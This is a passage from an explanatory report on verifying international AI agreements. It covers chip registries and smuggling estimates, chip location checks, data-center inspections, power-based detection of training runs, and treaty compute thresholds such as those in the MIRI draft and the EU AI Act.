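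Belfield thinks the threat would work because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. They go out of date so quickly that a country without new supplies would soon fall behind. (This is only true while others keep improving their chips. Under an agreement that froze progress, as MIRI's draft aims to, an old stockpile would keep its value for much longer.)

His plan has four phases. In the first, every advanced chip gets a unique identifier and an entry in a registry, which could start with reports from just six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second adds random audits and a chain of custody that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. The third requires security features on the chips, and the fourth makes access depend on the agency's findings. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that these chips are less than 1 percent of high-end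 chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the plan would have little effect on most of the electronics industry.

Belfield raises the objections that his agreement would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, divide the world into states that are allowed a technology and states that are not, and possibly antagonize China. He replies that American export controls already create these problems, and that his agreement would at least offer excluded countries a way to end their exclusion.

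Belfield's plan is easier to start than MIRI's because it needs only the few countries that dominate the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But he expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, which would then have a strong incentive to smuggle chips and build its own. He wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be small, but the evidence since then is considerably worse for his proposal.

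### The supply chain and China's part in it

Tracking chips from the factory is plausible because so few factories can make them. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues' 2025 figures, and probably only two or three of its plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging then joins memory and processor in a single module. A chip has to pass through all these steps, so inspectors who missed it at one could still find it at another.

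Chip design is becoming less concentrated. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NVIDIA designed the vast majority of AI chips, but Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone were equivalent to about 2 million H100s. This makes little difference to inspectors as long as the new designers also have TSMC make their chips.

Most of TSMC's advanced plants are in Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty as a state if China were a party. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. TSMC's plants could be inspected under a similar arrangement.

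China's own chip industry is the main exception to this concentration. It is growing, but it had not ended the concentration by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes two bottlenecks. Export controls on chipmaking equipment make it expensive for China to produce chips at the scale the largest models need, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory are probably a third bottleneck. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that all the computing capacity China had made or legally imported by the end of 2025 was roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, less than Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026.

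The pattern may not last. ASML still expected China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. NVIDIA said in November that it had stopped selling H200s, the most advanced chips it was allowed to ship to China, which gives Chinese developers another reason to buy domestic chips. New Chinese factories would be open to inspection under the MIRI draft, since China would have agreed to inspections, but under Belfield's agreement they would be outside the system and would make the reward less valuable.

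### How many chips escape

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total computing capacity and about 3 percent of the world's. (Epoch AI converts chips to H100s by their 8-bit speed, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit, but for most chips this makes little difference.)

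Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up chips reported as smuggled in indictments and news investigations, along with chips that appear to be missing, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes undetected, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

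The second method started with vendors inside China, where selling these chips is legal and traders advertise them openly. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was about 700,000. The final estimate is a weighted blend of the two methods' results.

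The agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but each depends on a guess. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected at similar rates. Two cases also make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and prosecutors have not proved either in court.

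Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Its researchers called these data patchy and used several sources to estimate that about 140,000 chips entered China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended this work through 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents.

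One of the two big cases shows how a chip register could help. According to news reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. Routinely comparing sales and site records would have revealed the discrepancy earlier, whether or not Megaspeed broke the rules. Customs records can show similar discrepancies. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

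Leakage on this scale would be a serious problem for a treaty with low limits. One percent of Epoch AI's central estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents, which at full speed could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in under two days. But smuggling under export controls is an imperfect guide to smuggling under that draft, because China currently has no duty to block chips that the US doesn't want it to have. As a party to the treaty, China would have to register its chips and let inspectors look for unregistered ones. The estimates are better evidence about Belfield's agreement, which, like export controls, would depend on denying chips to countries that want them.

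### Checking where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location. In one method, a trusted server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

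Engineers have demonstrated location verification on H100s, which can already sign messages to prove their identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The weakness is that someone who extracted a chip's signing key could put it in another device near the server that checks the location, then send the chip anywhere.

American lawmakers have been trying to require location checks since May 2025, when they introduced the Chip Security Act. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reported that congressional leaders cleared it on December 3, 2026 for the final version of the annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law at that point, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for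 half a century.

The bill's requirement has become looser. The text that the House Rules Committee (2025) published would have required a "chip security mechanism" on each covered product before export. By November 2026 the bill also accepted site inspections or sworn statements from companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Sworn statements are a weak safeguard against shell companies that disappear after one shipment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that signals from the chip would be the cheapest of the permitted methods, and MIT Technology Review considered those signals the hardest to evade.

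NVIDIA's industry association opposed the bill in March, saying the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring processors. The software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

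TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, and that NVIDIA also plans physical inspections but has not said what happens to customers who refuse. This is a real but small advance over having no location system, since Broadcom shipped about eight times as many TPUs in a single quarter.

Some security specialists oppose built-in location checks altogether. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the feature would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. The risk is probably modest for a chip that only signs a message, and much greater for one that executes commands from outside.

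### Limiting chips from a distance

Other proposed mechanisms would control what a chip can do. A networking limit caps how fast chips can exchange data, so that owners cannot combine them into the large clusters that training requires. Under remote licensing, a chip slows down or stops when its signed permit expires unless it receives a new one, so smuggled chips would eventually become useless. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require such a license. The Chip Security Act would only locate chips, not disable them.

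Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A secure processor beside the AI chip could record the chip's memory and control which other chips it connects to. A case around them would destroy the chip if someone opened it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

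The MIRI draft permits mechanisms like these but does not rely on them, because its authors think owners could exploit weaknesses in current chips to bypass the monitoring. They cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms able to resist covert attacks by a capable state that fears being caught. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress in the following year and still expected development to take two to five years. Deploying the mechanisms would take more time. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated that producing new secure chips might take four years, while Scher and colleagues hope that modifying existing chips would take one or two years if states are already tracking those chips.

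A treaty needs stronger security than the American bill. Congress wants to catch smugglers, and a signed message may be enough for that if few smugglers can extract a key from a chip. A treaty would have to work against a government that owns the chips, can take them apart in its own laboratories, and can refuse to install updates. For this reason, the MIRI draft begins with inspectors and cameras on site.

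Remote shutdown also has a political problem. The MIRI draft mentions mechanisms that would let the council disable chips when it cannot verify compliance. But if inspectors suspected the United States or China of violating the agreement, that country could veto the shutdown. The mechanism would therefore be useful mainly against other countries, which may be reluctant to buy chips that the council could disable.

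### What the chips are computing

Even a perfect register would not show whether chips were answering customers' questions or training a model above the legal limit. American rules already go beyond location for this reason. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that, under the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips, a data center abroad can need a license to start supplying significant computing power to a company based in China, even with chips it already has. That rule depends on who is using the chips. NVIDIA's location software cannot identify the user, and a customer can hide their identity by using a false name on the rental contract. Even the customer's real name wouldn't reveal whether the chips are training a model or running one. Inspectors need access to the data centers to find that out.

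## Regulating data centers as declared facilities

Data centers are the best place to check how owners use their chips, because inspectors can enter the building, count the hardware and measure its electricity use. A rule for data centers first sets a size threshold for the sites it covers. The state then declares those sites and the chips in them, inspectors confirm the inventory, and continuous monitoring tracks what the chips are doing.

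### The size test

The MIRI draft applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so both limits allow 16 of them. For other chips, the two limits can allow very different numbers:

| NVIDIA chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory per chip | Most chips under the speed limit | Most chips under the memory limit |
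|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 0.33 | 24 GB | 47 | 53 |

A site has to stay within both the speed and memory limits. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so it takes only ten H200s to form a covered cluster, compared with seventeen H100s. For the slower H20, the memory limit reduces the permitted number from 106 to 13.

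A model has to fit in the memory of the chips that train it. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight itself and the numbers used to adjust it, so 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with about 80 billion weights. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters. A drawback is that it also covers small groups of chips like the H20, which are much better at running models than at training them.

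Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Internet connections outside data centers are usually slower than 25 gigabits per second. The definition doesn't mention ownership, so two companies that rent space in one building could together have a covered cluster even if neither had bought 17 chips.

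The limit of 16 is a compromise, because a lower one would leave less room for secret training but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need a hundred times as long to reach the level at which training is banned. Few individuals own that much hardware. Scher and colleagues think the limit may eventually have to fall to eight.

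### Declarations and inspections

Each state would submit its first chip register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update it every 90 days. The register would also describe how the chips connect to each other. Because owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, inspectors could check a site without waiting for the next update. If the register lists 20,000 chips at a site and the owner has given notice that 500 of them will leave on Tuesday, inspectors should find 19,500 on Wednesday.

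The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state would not be allowed to spread its chips over so many sites that monitoring became infeasible, and the agreement's technical body could order it to use fewer. Owners of large data centers would keep their buildings and chips. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could take private property for this purpose if it paid compensation.

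Counting chips requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Some businesses also have permanent inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, stations two at each commercial nuclear power plant.

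An operator might still keep chips in a part of the building that inspectors never see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a facility's design during construction, when hidden rooms are easier to find.

Inspectors would also need access to places that a state has not declared. The draft provides for challenge inspections, in which one party asks for access to a suspicious site in another's territory. The council would have to approve them, so the United States or China could probably veto a visit to its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

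### Finding undeclared sites

Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are informed guesses, since nobody has run a trial in which one team hides data centers and another looks for them.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly write in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. The main sign is their cooling equipment. This only weakly confirms the MIRI estimate, because they build on the MIRI draft and take their satellite figure from earlier work by Joshua Clymer.

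The best independent evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tried to map the world's large AI data centers using permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located sites holding 15 percent of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Intelligence agencies would presumably find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used only public sources. Epoch AI linked far more of the chips, 15.7 million, to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A million chips would be enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16.

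The draft's size limit is about 600 times smaller than what satellites can reliably detect. Sixteen H100s and their servers use roughly 20 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars. To find clusters of that size, a government would have to require owners to report them, check sales records, interview technicians and send the police to suspicious addresses. These methods could work well against a company hiding chips from its government, but as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, they are much less useful if the government itself is hiding the chips.

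Hiding a large site is risky because building one takes many people. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would miss. Few companies know how to build one, and any of their employees could reveal it.

The search also gets harder over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years and about 100 in four. On MIRI's scale, finding the project would go from probably easy to difficult.

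Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search only for the chips that existed when the agreement began.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Suppose the operator of a data center declares that its 10,000 H100s run only chatbots. The MIRI draft lists several methods that inspectors could combine to check this.

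The operator would declare its workloads, including which model ran on which chips and when. It would also keep the code, the model and records of the inputs and outputs. Inspectors would then repeat random samples of this work. For a chatbot, they would give the declared model a stored request and compare the new answer with the recorded one. For a permitted training run, they would start from a saved copy of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training on the declared data, and check whether the result approximately matched the next saved copy.

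The match is only approximate because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, even when the operator is honest. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fabricate records that pass this test, so inspectors would need further checks.

Re-running samples can confirm that the declared work took place, but the chips may also have done something else. Inspectors therefore have to account for all the chips' time. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours at full speed, or 4 percent of the total. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take only 0.4 percent. That is less than the 1 percent margin of error in plutonium accounting, and chip time is harder to account for, because a chip's speed varies with the task and it often waits for data. A treaty with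 a higher limit would be much easier to verify this way.

Electricity use provides a separate check on whether chips are doing training or inference. During training, all the chips calculate at high power and then use less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests start and finish at different times. Training also comes closer to the hardware's maximum power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent of the rated power unused at its peaks, compared with about 21 percent for inference.

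Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter on a data center's power supply could pick up this rhythm. In simulated five-minute recordings, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator hadn't tried to disguise. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of the recordings without a large training run. With 288 such periods in a day, a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms daily, so inspectors would have to look for repeated alarms. Other machinery with a similar cycle can trigger the alarm too. The results are promising because the meter is cheap and doesn't require access to anyone's code, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center.

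Sensors closer to the chips have been tested on real hardware. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp in which a probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. In another study they cite, software using the chip's own readings identified training with 98 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses measurements from an H200 chip. Temperature readings are less informative than power readings, but they can help confirm that chips an operator has declared idle are off.

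Network traffic can also help distinguish training from inference, because training usually involves far more communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart propose a networking limit based on this difference, under which groups of, say, 128 chips could communicate quickly among themselves but would have only a slow connection to the outside. A connection of 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a home internet line, could deliver thousands of recipe-length chatbot answers every second. But to train a model with 100 billion weights across several groups, the chips would normally have to exchange about 200 gigabytes at each of many thousands of steps, and each exchange would take more than four hours.

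Such a limit needs little new technology and does not reveal the operator's code. However, a single group of 128 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about three months at full speed. Enforcing that ban would require smaller groups, which might not be able to hold large models. The limit also becomes less useful if developers find ways to train with less communication.

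Telling training from inference is not enough to enforce most rules. Power readings might show that a data center is training a model, but not whether that model is a small medical one or a forbidden general one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat this classification as a supplement to re-running samples and accounting for the chips' time.

If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and lets inspectors confirm that they stay off. Because poor verification could lose the owner the use of its chips, the owner would have a strong incentive to help inspectors improve it. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this last resort when they conclude that monitoring declared sites is feasible. Their conclusion is reasonable as a technical matter, but governments might be unwilling to shut down a data center on which hospitals and banks depend.

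### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues organize these and several other methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to verify an agreement on its own, which would require showing that declarations are accurate and the declared work is permitted, that known data centers are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no large hidden clusters. The working paper draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, but RAND released it before formal peer review.

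| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Major security problems to solve, and owners may have to replace existing chips | The monitored state may control the chips or their suppliers |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data that passes between chips | The best versions require redesigned hardware | Encrypted traffic is unreadable without the keys |
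| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power and other readings with declared work, and re-run samples | Unsolved technical problems, and inspectors need secure computers for the analysis | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Could start soon | Violators may use a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Could start soon | Employees may lie successfully |
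| National intelligence | Governments use spies and intercepted communications | Already exists | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues do not estimate the cost of each layer, but some of their figures give a sense of the scale. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Sensors would be cheaper, but precise measurements might require one per chip, or millions in total. Using one per server rack would require far fewer sensors but widen the margin of error. Research funding has been far smaller, with work on one leading design for secure monitoring devices receiving $4.1 million in grants in 2024.

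The layers that depend on people are the most practical in the short term, because many employees work on each advanced model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest encouraging whistleblowers with financial rewards, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between employees and inspectors. They also warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs, leaving fewer potential witnesses.

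The six layers are probably less independent than the framework implies. A government that can threaten engineers' families makes whistleblower programs and interviews less effective and sources harder for foreign intelligence agencies to recruit. The technical layers could also fail together if a state found a way to tamper with equipment on its own territory.

The framework is also meant for larger violations than those the MIRI draft tries to prevent. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. For example, 5,000 H100s running at full speed for three months would perform nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 40 times the threshold for the draft's ban. They expect the sensors' margin of error to hide smaller projects. Their findings are therefore more encouraging for an agreement that limits only the largest projects than for the MIRI draft.

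### Military sites, trade secrets and cloud customers

Military computers are a problem because the draft's examples of covered clusters include every supercomputer. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, simulates nuclear weapons and has more than 40,000 AMD chips that could also train AI models. Under the draft, the United States would have to prove to China that El Capitan was not training AI models.

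The draft allows different methods for such places. A sensitive site might admit foreign inspectors less often and rely more on automatic monitoring. A power meter outside the building, for example, would reveal less than an inspector inside it. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may see this as unfair. Special treatment would also give a government that wanted to cheat a reason to do so at a military site. The IAEA has a similar weakness, because its model safeguards agreement lets states withdraw nuclear material from inspection for permitted military uses such as submarine fuel.

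Companies would worry about their secrets, especially their weights and training methods. Baker and colleagues propose checking these in a "trusted cluster", a small, secure computing center that both sides help protect. The inspectors would provide and operate the computers so that they could trust the results. The monitored country would control the building and everything that left it, so inspectors might take away only a "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure a "tall order".

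Even a simple sensor could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest that all countries use the same published design, keep the sensors off the internet and take random samples apart. They also note that a list of data centers could help an enemy choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

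In cloud computing, the company that owns the chips may not know what its customers are doing with them. A facility rule handles this better than an export control, because inspectors check what the chips are doing, whoever the customer is. The MIRI draft would let customers in countries outside the agreement rent monitored chips, though the parties could later forbid this.

However, inspectors would sometimes need a customer's code and data to re-run samples, and many cloud companies promise to keep these private. It could also be unclear whether to blame the customer, the cloud company or the government for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice. Other countries could then treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity.

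### Concentrating compute in a few places

Inspectors could be more thorough if they had fewer sites to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that only the MIRI draft requires states to consolidate chips into monitored facilities. Even under that draft, each country would keep its own data centers.

A more ambitious plan would put most of the compute for advanced AI in a few internationally run facilities. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by a US government committee in 1946, proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology. An international authority would own and operate the most dangerous plants, which would be spread among several countries so that none could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. The United States took a modified version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected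 it.

Shared data centers would allow permanent international staff to monitor every large training run. Countries and companies could use the chips remotely under the same rules, and the staff could cut the power if a user broke the rules. This would avoid some disputes over access to national data centers, although governments would probably still refuse to move their military computing abroad.

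The main danger is that the host country could take over a facility. A site with 100,000 H100s running at full speed could reach the MIRI draft's threshold for banned training in under three hours, and could complete a run a hundred times larger in 12 days. Other countries would have little time to respond unless they could disable the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan has the same problem, because any agreement that leaves many chips working allows a short breakout time (the time a country needs to reach the forbidden result once it stops complying). They estimate that rebuilding could take a decade or more if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, but they think the benefits of permitted AI justify keeping the chips.

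International control would also give the facility's managers a great deal of power over who could use advanced AI and for what. Baker and colleagues warn that even ordinary verification can centralize power, and recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Governments would still have to track chip production and search for hidden clusters, because shared facilities would not control chips that never reached them.

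## Regulating training runs by the computation they use

Registers of chips and inspections of data centers help governments find out where computation happens. An agreement must also specify which computations it forbids, and most drafts do this by limiting the size of training runs.

Drafters focus on training because it is the last chance to stop a dangerous model from existing. Scher and colleagues argue that if people can cause a catastrophe just by running a model, governments that act after training must also control its use, which requires much more intrusive measures.

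Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A developer knows beforehand how big the model will be, how much data it will use and how many chips are reserved for it. A regulator can use these figures to estimate the computation and decide whether to allow the run. The drafts therefore use total computation, measured in FLOP, as a proxy for capability.

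### How to estimate a run's computation

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Running the model takes two operations per weight for each token. Training takes those two plus about four more to work backward through the model and calculate how each weight should change.

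Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Epoch AI lists for the model's training computation.

Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count toward the computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give a figure 18 times too high.

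A second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time and actual speed. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer uses H100s for 370,000 chip-hours. At full speed, the chips would perform 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's figure is 6.5 × 10^23, which implies that they ran at about half speed. Inspectors could compare the results of the two methods, because if a developer understated the amount of training data, the reported data would not account for all the chip-hours.

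Without a developer's records, outsiders have to estimate how much compute a training run used. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI may estimate this from the model's test scores. When it tested this method on models whose training compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. An error of that size would make it hard to accuse a developer of exceeding a limit of 10^24 FLOP, so enforcing a treaty would require access to the developer's own records.

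The treaty also has to define an operation, since chips perform more operations per second in shorter number formats. The MIRI draft counts the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit numbers. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting operations in other formats, so a developer could argue that a run in 16-bit arithmetic contains almost no FLOP.

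### The rules and the models they would cover

Miotti's treaty has two thresholds. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, states would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems. Taken literally, this would have outlawed GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and released eight months before the treaty appeared. The MIRI draft has the same limit for new training but lets people keep using older models.

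Miotti's treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however much computation they use. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban similarly covers chemicals that are not on its lists. However, Miotti's treaty defines human-level AI only as human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, so governments could disagree about whether a particular system qualifies.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty does not set a specific compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would let the national AI safety institutes choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it and add other measures if necessary. Audits would take place at intervals during development, and public evaluators could examine a model's inner workings. The developer would have to pause unless the institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable.

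The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They define the most serious category by capability and use training computation as evidence of capability. A model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the developer may contest this presumption and that the Commission can designate other models. The developer has to notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, but the law doesn't ban training runs of any size.

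Exceeding a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is one criterion for counting a model as general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model must also be able to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A specialized weather model can therefore exceed 10^23 FLOP without being covered by these rules.

| FLOP | Time on one H100 at full speed | Rule above this level | Examples near or above this level |
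|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 12 days | Miotti: safeguards and audits | 1 billion parameters, 170 billion tokens |
| 10^22 | 4 months | MIRI draft: prior approval and monitoring | 2 billion parameters, 850 billion tokens |
| 10^23 | 3 years | EU: possible general-purpose model | 4 billion parameters, 4.2 trillion tokens |
| 10^24 | 32 years | Miotti and MIRI draft: ban | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) |
| 10^25 | 320 years | EU: presumed systemic risk | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25), Llama 3.1 405B (4 × 10^25) |
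| 10^26 | 3,200 years | President Biden's 2023 order: reporting (revoked in 2025) | Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |

The drafts with bans would have a much greater effect than the laws. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, at about 500 times the limit in the MIRI draft. Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the newest are from mid-2025. The list has no figures for GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2, the leading models of November 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an online commentary, gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

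A fixed threshold will cover more models as developers use more computation. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator who wants to examine only the leading models would therefore have to keep raising the threshold. But if a treaty is meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability, its threshold would have to fall, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation.

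### A monitored run under the MIRI draft

Suppose Brazil has joined the MIRI agreement, and a Brazilian university wants to train a translation model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The run would take 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the Monitored Threshold of 10^22, where oversight begins, and below the Strict Threshold of 10^24, where the ban begins. Article IV of the draft sets out the rules for such a run.

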